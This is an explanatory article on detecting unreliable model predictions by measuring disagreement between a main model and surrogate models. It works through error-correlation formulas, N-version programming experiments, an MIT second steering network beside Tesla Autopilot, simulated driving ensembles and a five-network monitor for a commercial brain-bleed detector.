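# Disagreement between a main model and surrogate models as a live estimate of prediction uncertainty under distribution shift

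## How comparing two models can reveal an unreliable prediction

A machine-learning model learns from examples that come with the correct answer, or label. Once the model is in use, labels are mostly unavailable. A program that reads brain scans, for example, produces a result in seconds, but the confirmed diagnosis may arrive weeks later or never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications on monitoring deployed systems, describes a common workaround in which engineers measure how far the incoming data have drifted from the training data and use that drift as a proxy for lost accuracy.

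Such a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution. Often the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same, which is called covariate shift. For example, fog makes a pedestrian harder to see, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

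A model's own confidence would be a convenient warning of wrong predictions if it were reliable. Many models attach a probability to each output, and a model is well calibrated when the outputs it gives with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists overconfidence among the basic obstacles to using neural networks in cars and surgical robots, since a network can make a confident error, in which it assigns a high probability to a wrong output.

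Comparing the outputs of a main model and a surrogate model can reveal an unreliable prediction. The main model is the one whose outputs people use and whose reliability is in question. The surrogate runs on the same input only for comparison. The method is label-free, meaning that it doesn't need the correct answer. If the two outputs differ on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they match, both may be right or both may be wrong in the same way, and the outputs alone can't distinguish these cases.

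### From two outputs to a decision

The main model and one or more surrogates each receive the same input x. A small program then computes a disagreement score from their outputs. The score rises as the outputs differ more, and computing it requires no label. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the system accepts the main model's output; otherwise it abstains, switches to a backup or calls a human. Some systems have no main model and instead use the average or majority vote of several models that do the same task. These models are called members of an ensemble, and the score measures the spread of their outputs.

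Engineers compared the outputs of two programs to detect errors long before they applied the method to neural networks. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs ran on different microprocessors. The system compared their outputs continuously and disconnected after a preset delay if the difference exceeded a threshold. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed. A warning is much less useful without a safe fallback, which both of these systems had. The A310 could fly and land using backup procedures, and a train can wait at a red light.

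The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss an error compared with interrupting a correct output. A lower threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more correct outputs. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct output. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Ferreira and colleagues want monitors judged on how well they find incorrect predictions. Many studies instead reward a detector for flagging out-of-distribution inputs, but some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and the model gets some familiar ones wrong.

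The score described so far applies to one input and is available in time to act on it. Pooling the same comparison over a batch of inputs can help show whether the main model still works in a new hospital or a new season. The disagreement rate is the fraction of inputs in the batch on which the two models give different answers. At least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If two models differ on 20% of a batch, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more of it. A low disagreement rate does not guarantee low error rates, because two bad models can give the same wrong answers. Even an excellent estimate for the batch does not identify which scans a radiologist should read again.

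### What the surrogate learned from

Surrogates come in two main kinds, and their disagreement has a different meaning in each.

One kind of surrogate learns the task independently from true labels, perhaps with different data or a different design. When its prediction differs from the main model's, at least one of the two is wrong, but the error may well be the surrogate's.

The other kind of surrogate learns to imitate the main model. It trains on the main model's outputs, so it needs no labels and can learn from any input the main model can process. It tends to disagree with the main model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, so disagreement is a reasonable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Disagreement is much weaker evidence of error, because the main model may be right where the imitator is poor. A perfect imitator would reproduce all of the main model's errors and never disagree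 with it. Improving an imitator too far therefore makes it useless for comparison, a problem that an independent surrogate does not have.

A surrogate can learn from both the true data and the main model's outputs. *Uncertainty estimation for time series forecasting via Gaussian process regression surrogates* (Erlygin, Zholobov and colleagues, 2023) adds a Gaussian process to a forecasting model that gives a single number with no margin of error. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose variance grows as an input moves away from its training points. This one was trained to fit the true data and to match the main model at randomly chosen extra inputs. In use, the main model supplies the forecast and the surrogate supplies the variance, so the system never calculates the difference between their outputs. Across three types of forecasting model, the method had an average calibration rank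 of 2.06 among four approaches (lower is better), compared with 2.37 for a surrogate trained only on the true data and 3.11 for the forecasting models' built-in estimates. Training the surrogate to imitate the main model seems to have helped overall, but for one of the three types, the surrogate trained only on the true data did slightly better.

### Three disagreement scores

For models that pick a category, the simplest score is the share of surrogates whose vote differs from the main model's:

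v(x) = (number of surrogates whose answer on x differs from the main model's) / K

where K is the number of surrogates. If two of five surrogates dissent, v is 0.4. With a single surrogate the score can only be 0 or 1, which leaves no room for tuning a threshold.

For numerical outputs, such as a steering angle or a force, the usual choice is the standard deviation. With outputs f₁ to f_M from M models and their mean f̄:

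s(x) = √( [ (f₁ − f̄)² + … + (f_M − f̄)² ] / (M − 1) )

For two models, the disagreement score is the absolute difference between their predictions divided by √2. The score is in the same units as the output, which helps when an engineer knows how many degrees of steering are dangerous.

The third score, mutual information, uses the probabilities that classifiers attach to their answers. It starts from entropy, a measure of how undecided a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, summed over the categories c. An even split between two categories has an entropy of 1 bit and complete certainty has 0. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the members' entropies:

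I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) [ H(p₁) + … + H(p_M) ]

Suppose two members each give "cat" and "dog" 50%. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each member's prediction, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The picture is ambiguous, but the two predictions are the same. Now suppose one member gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%. The averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only about 0.08, so the score is about 0.92. Subtracting the average entropy leaves only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between members, which is why researchers use this score to detect unfamiliar images. The score can miss errors that the members share, because it is also 0 when both give "cat" 99% and the animal is a dog.

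### Choosing what to ask

Machine-learning researchers first used disagreement between models to reduce the number of labels needed for training. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a learner that chooses which example to have labeled next. The learner trains a committee of models on the same labeled examples, drawing each model at random from all those that fit the examples. It then requests a label for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative.

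A simple illustration is a guessing game with a hidden number between 0 and 1, in which the reply to each guess is "higher" or "lower". Most random guesses soon become useless because they fall outside the interval still in doubt, where every model in the committee predicts the same correct reply. A guess that splits the committee always falls inside that interval. With a very large committee, each guess chosen this way halves the interval and yields one bit of information, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of guesses, whereas with random guesses it shrinks only in inverse proportion. The value of a guess in this scheme is the entropy of the committee's expected split, which equals the mutual information when every member is certain of its own answer, because the average-entropy term is then zero.

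In a companion paper, *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) came even closer to a live monitor. They analysed a committee as a filter on a random stream of inputs and proved that the exponential gain can hold with just two members. If the committee called a human instead of asking for the label, the design would be much the same as the one above.

In their 1992 work, Seung and colleagues assumed that some model of the chosen type reproduces the true rule perfectly. The true rule is then always among the remaining candidates, so if they all agree on an input, their answer must be correct. Deployed systems don't have this guarantee. For example, when networks are trained on clear weather and tested in fog, every network that fits the clear-weather data may be wrong about fog in the same way.

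For numerical outputs, an exact identity shows what the spread of an ensemble contains and what it omits. In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, defined the ambiguity of an ensemble on an input as the average squared distance of its members from their mean. They then showed, by adding and subtracting the true value and expanding the squares, that

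squared error of the ensemble mean = average squared error of the members − ambiguity

Computing the ambiguity requires no labels. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the ambiguity cannot exceed the members' average error. A large ambiguity therefore guarantees a large average error, but a small ambiguity does not guarantee a small one.

If three ensemble members output 11, 12 and 13, their mean is 12 and their ambiguity is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the true value is 12, the members' average squared error is also 0.67 and the ensemble mean is exactly right. If the true value is 20, the average squared error is 64.67 and the ensemble's is 64. The ambiguity is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby write that low ambiguity need not imply low error, and that the members of a strongly biased ensemble implement very similar functions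 and so "agree on inputs even outside the training set". When they trained five small networks on a square wave, error and ambiguity rose and fell together quite closely, though not perfectly. The spread can therefore be a good guide to error in practice, but the identity alone does not guarantee this.

### How often both models are wrong

For yes/no questions one can put a number on the errors that slip through. False agreement is the event that two models give the same wrong answer, so that no warning appears. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write its probability in terms of the two error rates p₁ and p₂ and the error correlation ρ, which measures how far the two models' errors fall on the same inputs beyond what chance would give:

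false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The product p₁p₂ is the probability that both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. The remaining term is the covariance, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. A yes/no variable with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to false statements that two language models both accept. It holds for any yes/no task, because two models that both answer a yes/no question wrongly must give the same answer.

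If a main model is wrong on 5% of inputs, a surrogate is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of inputs. That is a tenth of the main model's errors, so the surrogate exposes the other 90%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation, ρ, of 0.36 between language models of the same family. At that correlation, false agreement rises by 0.36 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 2.4 percentage points, to about 2.9% of inputs. The surrogate then exposes only 43% of the main model's errors, even though both models are as accurate as before. If the surrogate repeats every error of the main model, it exposes none.

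| Main model wrong on 5%, surrogate on 10% | Independent errors | ρ = 0.36 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, no warning | 0.5% | 2.9% | 5% |
| Main model's errors that the surrogate exposes | 90% | 43% | 0% |
| Inputs that raise a warning | 14% | 9.3% | 5% |
| Warnings in which the main model is the one at fault | 32% | 23% | 0% |
| Error rate where the two models agree | 0.6% | 3.1% | 5.3% |

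The bottom row probably matters most to an operator, since it gives the error rate of the outputs that the system accepts. If the two models' errors are independent, the comparison cuts the main model's error rate from 5% to 0.6%. With moderate correlation, the rate falls only to 3.1%. At the highest correlation, the accepted outputs are slightly worse than the main model's outputs as a whole, because the system discards only correct answers. The number of warnings also falls as the correlation grows, so an operator who watched only the warnings would think the system was improving.

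Choosing a more unusual surrogate can add many warnings while barely reducing false agreement, because unusual models are often less accurate and both terms of the formula depend on accuracy. Suppose we replace the 10% surrogate with one that is wrong on 20% of inputs and has a correlation of only 0.2 with the main model. False agreement falls only from 2.9% to 2.7%, while warnings interrupt the operator on about 20% of inputs instead of 9%.

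Comparing two models can catch more errors when a task has many possible answers, because two wrong models may still disagree. If one image classifier labels a picture of a wolf "fox" and the other labels it "sofa", their disagreement signals a problem even though both are wrong. When both models are wrong, the comparison misses the error only if their answers are identical, so extra categories help little if both tend to make the same mistake, such as answering "husky". With numerical outputs, the comparison misses the error when the two wrong values differ by less than the threshold.

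### Why separate development does not give independent errors

The usefulness of the comparison depends on the correlation between the models' errors, which separate development might keep near zero. Software engineers tested this idea in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method first appeared in 1978, and its cost largely confined it to safety-critical work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. The argument that N-version programming improves reliability assumes that separately written programs fail independently.

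Knight and Leveson tested this assumption and published the full results in 1986. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases, compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked 28th program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

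Twenty-three of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if they had failed independently at the observed rates. On two cases, eight programs failed. In the statistical test, the result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts.

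Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the overlap did not come from classmates thinking alike. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 cases, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all 71 as well. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0.

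Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one experiment with a short program and may not carry over to other applications. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Comparing outputs might still have caught some of the 1,255 shared failures, because two programs that fail on the same case can produce different wrong outputs. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. For the most critical systems, which require extremely low failure rates, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence.

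Why should people who never met make the same mistake? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an answer that needs no contact between the programmers at all. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Pick two versions at random, with no influence of one on the other. On that particular input they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets gives

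probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two models failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean alone. The actual probability also includes the variance, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a pair of coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 in one room and 0.6 in another. If someone picks a room at random and tosses both coins there, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but they are always in the same room, so their chances of landing tails rise and fall together.

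The result holds on average over pairs of versions, and a particular pair may do better or worse. It also applies to trained models if θ(x) is the probability that a freshly trained model errs on x. It accommodates covariate shift as well, since the proportions of the inputs change while the difficulty of each input stays the same.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with an error probability of θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A single model is then wrong on 5.9% of inputs. If two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.35% of inputs. The actual rate is 2.5%, about seven times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs. Now suppose a distribution shift raises the share of hard inputs to 40%. The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which nine in ten models are wrong on each of these hard inputs.

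| Two models on a yes/no task | 10% hard, θ = 0.5 | 40% hard, θ = 0.5 | 40% hard, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 5.9% | 20.6% | 36.6% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 0.35% | 4.2% | 13.4% |
| Both wrong, according to the model | 2.5% | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| Disagreement rate | 6.8% | 21.2% | 8.4% |
| Error rate where the two models agree | 2.7% | 12.7% | 35.4% |

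In the middle column, the disagreement rate gives a partial warning. Errors become 3.5 times as common and disagreements about three times as common, so anyone monitoring the disagreement rate would notice a problem. But the error rate among outputs on which the models agree also rises, from 2.7% to 12.7%. Accepting every output the models agree on may therefore no longer be sensible after the shift, even if it was before, and the agreed outputs alone don't show that they have become less reliable.

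The last column is the dangerous case because more than a third of all outputs are wrong, yet the disagreement rate has hardly changed from its starting value. Two models disagree on an input of difficulty θ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.5 and then falls. Disagreement can therefore track error only while the models split on hard inputs. When an input misleads nearly all of them, they agree about as much as they do on an easy one.

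Adding more models doesn't help in this case. Eckhardt and Lee found that a majority vote gets worse with every added version on inputs where θ exceeds 0.5, since the majority is then usually wrong. Even well below that level, a modest increase in difficulty can require many more versions. In one of their hypothetical examples, nine versions were enough to keep the voting system's failure probability under one in a billion when 5% of versions failed on the hardest inputs, but 21 were needed when 15% failed.

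Eckhardt and Lee draw all versions from one population, for which the same inputs are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. They showed that such diversity lowers the chance of failing together and that, in theory, joint failures can be even rarer than if the versions failed independently. For example, if method A finds one tenth of the inputs hard and method B a different tenth, with the same values of θ as before, each model is still wrong on 5.9% of inputs, but the two are wrong together on only 0.11%, compared with 0.35% for independent errors. This gain lasts only while the two methods find different inputs hard. If a shift replaces easy inputs making up 5% of the traffic with a new kind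 of input that is hard for both methods, the two models are wrong together on 1.4% of inputs, about twice the rate for independent errors after the shift.

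## A second steering network beside Tesla Autopilot

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Jenik and Reimer, 2017) describes a second steering system that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology installed in a Tesla Model S. A screen warned the driver when this system disagreed with the car's own. The main model was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane using camera software from the supplier Mobileye. Autopilot's inner workings are proprietary, but comparing the two systems requires only Autopilot's output, a steering angle.

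The surrogate was a convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images, that also produced a steering angle. Its input was three difference images showing how the camera picture had changed over the past second. A program made them by taking frames a third of a second apart and subtracting each from the next. Subtraction removes whatever stays the same and brings out moving features such as lane markings. Of the five kinds of input the group tried, this one gave the smallest steering error, and a single colour picture gave the largest.

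The data came from 16 Teslas and covered 420 hours of driving on Autopilot, or about 45 million video frames. They included 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. Since cars mostly drive straight, a network trained on all the frames would be biased towards small steering angles. The group therefore capped the number of frames for each one-degree range of steering angle, which left about 100,000 for training and 50,000 for validation.

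### From steering angles to a warning

The disagreement score takes three steps:

1. Limit both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, then divide by 10, so that each lies between −1 and 1.
2. Take the difference between the two at every frame and add up the differences over one second, which is 30 frames.
3. Give a warning if the sum exceeds a threshold. The group settled on 10.

If the sum uses absolute differences, a total of 10 means that the two systems differed by 3.3 degrees on average for a full second. A single frame can add no more than 2, so a brief flicker in either output doesn't set off a warning. Limiting the angles to 10 degrees can hide disagreement on sharp bends. If one system outputs 15 degrees and the other 40, both count as 10 and the difference is zero.

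The score also covers only steering, so it shows no disagreement when both systems steer straight at an obstacle, even if one of them would have braked. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 accident in which neither the driver nor Autopilot recognised a white-sided lorry against a bright sky as it turned across the car's path.

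A webcam on the dashboard filmed the road, a small NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer ran the steering network, and a connection to the car's internal data network supplied the actual steering angle. A 23-inch screen over the centre console showed the network's steering angle, the actual angle and the warning. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds. Fridman and colleagues write that during a demonstration in evening rush hour, the system appeared to work reliably and helped to warn the driver several times. They give no count of warnings or false alarms from the road, so the evidence for the method comes from the recorded data.

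### What the 90.4% measures

To test the score, the group drew one-second windows evenly from the periods around disengagements (five seconds before to one second after) and from all other Autopilot driving. They varied the threshold and recorded the rates of false alarms and missed disengagements. The mean of these two rates was lowest, at 9.6%, with a threshold of 10. The reported accuracy of 90.4% is 100% minus this mean.

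The abstract of the later workshop paper, *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019), claims instead that the system can predict 90.4% of the disengagements that humans had labelled as challenging. That figure would be the share of disengagements caught, which depends on only one of the two error rates. The body of the paper describes no such labelling and treats all 6,500 disengagements as challenging. The body's version of the claim is the one to rely on, and it holds only for the evenly sampled windows.

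Even that figure may be somewhat inflated. The group seem to have chosen the threshold on the same windows they used to report the accuracy. Some windows also fall in the second after the disengagement, when the driver may already be steering, so their scores can reflect the driver's correction rather than Autopilot's steering.

A larger problem is that disengagements are rare. Suppose 1% of windows precede one, and the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate are both 9.6%. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 precede a disengagement, and the monitor flags about 90 of them. It also flags about 950 of the other 9,900. Only about 9% of its warnings are correct, and it is right on about 90% of all windows, while a monitor that never gave a warning would be right on 99%.

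The group's own data are slightly more favorable. They contain 6,500 disengagements in 420 hours, or about one every four minutes, so roughly 2% of the driving time fell within the five seconds before a disengagement.

| Windows that precede a disengagement | Warnings that are true, if both error rates are 9.6% |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 90% |
| 2.1%, as in the recorded driving | 17% |
| 1% | 9% |

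On an uneventful drive, a false-alarm rate of 9.6% means nearly six seconds of warnings in every minute. Most drivers would probably learn to ignore them. If 1% of windows precede a disengagement, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with no increase in misses, for half the warnings to be true.

The group also wanted to collect difficult examples for training, and false alarms do less harm for that purpose. *TakeAD* (2025) applies a similar rule in simulation, where they do little harm too. When a driving model's steering differs from a rule-based expert's by more than a set amount, the expert takes over for two seconds, and the recording becomes training data.

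A disengagement is also an imperfect label for an error. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) draws on real-road takeovers of a newer driving system, of which 35.8% involved navigation and 33.5% involved lane changes, not necessarily bad lane keeping. A driver who switches off Autopilot to take an exit is recorded as disengaging even if Autopilot was steering well. The data also counts a steering mistake as normal driving if the driver doesn't take over.

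### How independent the second network was

The surrogate that Fridman and colleagues describe as "independently trained" in their 2019 paper had a separate design from Autopilot, but it learned from the steering angles that Autopilot produced while keeping the lane. This avoided manual labelling, but it trained the surrogate to imitate Autopilot. If Autopilot consistently steers too close to the outside of a bend, the surrogate learns to do the same and the two agree. Drivers presumably took over when the steering became bad enough, which kept some errors out of the training data, but steady errors that they tolerated remained.

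Both systems also use the same kind of forward-facing camera image, so low sun or worn lane markings can cause errors in both at once.

The narrator of the demonstration video for *Arguing Machines* calls Autopilot "by far the superior" system, so when the two systems disagree, the surrogate is probably wrong more often than Autopilot. Disagreement could still predict disengagements if the scenes where the surrogate makes errors, such as merging lanes or sudden changes of light, also tend to be hard for Autopilot. In that case, the disagreement score would partly measure how unfamiliar a scene is. A driver might also want a warning about unfamiliar scenes, but a simpler signal might provide it just as well.

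A few numbers about speed and steering might have predicted many of the Tesla disengagements without a second network, but Fridman and colleagues did not test this. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to predict when a driving planner's path would be off by more than two metres on average. One monitor used only 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the current driving command and the planned path, and it reached an AUROC of 0.924. A monitor that read the planner's internal features reached 0.868, and combining the two brought no clear improvement. Both monitors had to be trained on labelled failures, which a disagreement score does not need.

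### The same comparison on photographs

The 2019 paper also contains a cleaner experiment, in which every input has a known correct answer. Fridman and colleagues used two image classifiers, ResNet-50 as the main model and VGG-16 as the surrogate, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with a thousand categories. They ran both classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and referred an image to a human whenever the classifiers' first choices differed. They assumed the human was always right.

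The classifiers disagreed on 11,645 images, or 23.3%. Correcting ResNet-50's mistakes on those images cut the error rate of its first choice from 25.2% to 10.7%. Correcting its mistakes on the same number of randomly chosen images would have cut the rate only to 19.3%, so the disagreements did pick out images that ResNet-50 was likely to get wrong. Combining the two models' predictions without human correction cut the error rate only to 24.4%.

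The paper's headline result, a fall in the error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%, uses a more lenient measure that counts an output as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. The human's workload was the same, but the model was wrong on only 22% of the referred images, compared with 62% on the stricter measure.

The remaining 10.7% of images are cases of false agreement, and they make up about 42% of ResNet-50's mistakes. The published rates are enough to work out the other outcomes as well:

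| Outcome | Share of images | Referred to the human? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| ResNet-50 right, VGG-16 wrong | 8.8% | Yes |
| ResNet-50 wrong, VGG-16 right | 5.0% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9.5% | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10.7% | No |

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 often fail on the same images, although Fridman and colleagues find it surprising that two networks with similar designs and the same training data "do not fail the same way". Both networks are wrong on 20.2% of images, whereas independent errors at the same rates would coincide on only 7.3%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.65. The comparison worked as well as it did largely because there were a thousand categories to choose from. In nearly two thirds of the ResNet-50 mistakes it exposed, VGG-16 was also wrong but picked a different category. On a yes/no task with the same overlap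 of errors, the comparison would have exposed only a fifth of ResNet-50's mistakes.

This test involved no distribution shift, since the validation images come from the same collection as the training images. It can't show whether the 10.7% would grow with a different kind of photograph, or whether the disagreement rate would rise with it.

### Later tests of redundant driving models

Redundant driving software has since reached production cars. NVIDIA says that in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. But the best-documented measurements of disagreement under distribution shift come from a simulator.

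In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained ensembles of DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network whose design also inspired the MIT surrogate. All members learned from the same sunny simulated driving and differed only through random variation in training. The researchers measured uncertainty as the spread of the members' steering outputs. They set the threshold for this score using only sunny driving, so they needed no examples of failure.

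The test drives took place in rain, fog, snow and darkness, or in sunshine with a deliberately faulty network steering. They included 265 failures, in which the car left the track. The table compares two ensembles with SelfOracle, an older monitor that measures only how unfamiliar the camera image is. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted. Both are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

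| Precision / recall | 5 networks | 50 networks | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 42% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 72% / 95% |
| Milder rain, fog and snow | 91% / 89% | 91% / 90% | 44% / 84% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 100% / 92% | 98% / 93% | 65% / 57% |
| Average | 78% / 94% | 96% / 94% | 60% / 79% |

These are strong results, and they took little compute. Five networks needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor. In extreme weather, though, SelfOracle gave fewer false alarms than the five networks. A monitor may not need disagreement to detect an obviously strange image. Mild weather was harder for the ensembles. Recall three seconds before a failure fell to 70% with either five networks or fifty. Earlier work found that three seconds is enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour.

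Precision would probably be lower on a real road. The evaluation included only three simulations of normal sunny driving, so failures were far more common than in real traffic. When failures are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Grewal and colleagues took their test drives from an earlier study, so the network that left the track was apparently not a member of the ensemble. The spread seems to have mainly indicated that the car was in a situation the members had not learned to handle.

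Networks that share a design, a camera and a training set can fail together in many ways. One remedy is to give the second system a different sensor. Aslam and colleagues compared objects detected by a camera system with those detected by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their monitor checks whether the two lists match within a zone around the car that depends on its speed and steering. A bright sky is less likely to mislead both a camera and lidar than two networks that share a camera. However, they tested the monitor only qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory. Ferreira and colleagues write that a backup sensor can't solve the problem of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck.

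Another remedy is to build the second system by a different method. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, kept the perception part of a learned driving system called UniAD and replaced its planner with hand-written ones. In 31 of the 182 simulated runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception. UniAD's planner sometimes did better. In one scenario, another car steered straight at the vehicle, and UniAD's planner accelerated out of danger while the slower hand-written planner was hit. Look did not test disagreement as a warning, but the planners sometimes failed in different situations, which such a warning requires. However, in the other 151 crashes the hand-written planner did not complete the route either, and both planners depended on the same detected objects.

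If no detector finds an object, comparing their outputs can't reveal it. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) illustrates this with two detectors and a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The best combination of their outputs gets two of the three objects right. A monitor that compared their outputs would flag the bicycle but miss the dog.

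## Five monitoring models for a brain-bleed detector

Hospitals use commercial software to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, which are X-ray images taken in slices through the head. A radiologist sees the software's answer but not how it was reached, just as the MIT group could not see inside Autopilot. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which a radiology lab at Stanford University built to monitor such products. Five neural networks (the surrogates) examine each scan alongside the detector (the main model), and the share that agree with the detector becomes a confidence level for the radiologist.

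### Monitoring without access to the detector

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the detector, but its maker does not disclose its design or training data. For each scan, the detector gives a yes or no and marks the slices that look suspicious. Other products give radiologists less information. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluates a product that looks for blood clots in the lungs and shows the radiologist only a yes/no flag for each scan.

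Estimating a detector's uncertainty with a surrogate requires only the scan and the detector's answer, while most other methods require more. Recalibrating the detector's probabilities requires access to those probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout requires the network itself, because it reruns the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies. Training several copies of the detector from different random starts requires its design and training data.

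The Stanford monitors were trained on true labels rather than the detector's outputs. The training data came from the Radiological Society of North America's 2019 public contest and included up to 18,370 head CT studies (a study is the full set of images from one examination), about 41% of which showed a bleed. The larger version of the system combines five networks of different depths from two families of image classifier, ResNet and DenseNet.

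The five networks may make the same errors despite their different architectures, because they all started from weights pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained on the same scans. Fang and colleagues modelled the design on the clinical practice of consulting several experts, but five radiologists would have learned from different patients. The detector may even have been trained on the same contest scans. The contest's licence rules out commercial use, but the lab had no way to check whether the detector's training data included them.

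Each of the five monitors outputs yes or no, so the confidence level has six possible values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

### Errors that all five monitors shared

The lab tested the system on 2,919 studies from its own institution, 45% of which contained a bleed. The preprint, from May 2025, gives these counts:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
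| All five monitors agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

Agreement was clearly informative, since the detector was wrong four times as often when at least one monitor disagreed with it as when all five agreed. But all five also agreed with the detector on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports these failures as 4% of cases. That figure (4.7% before rounding down) is a share of all scans, including the 2,327 that the detector classified correctly.

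The monitors' errors were far from independent. If each monitor had independently misread a fifth of the 592 scans that the detector got wrong, probably none of those scans would have been misread by all five.

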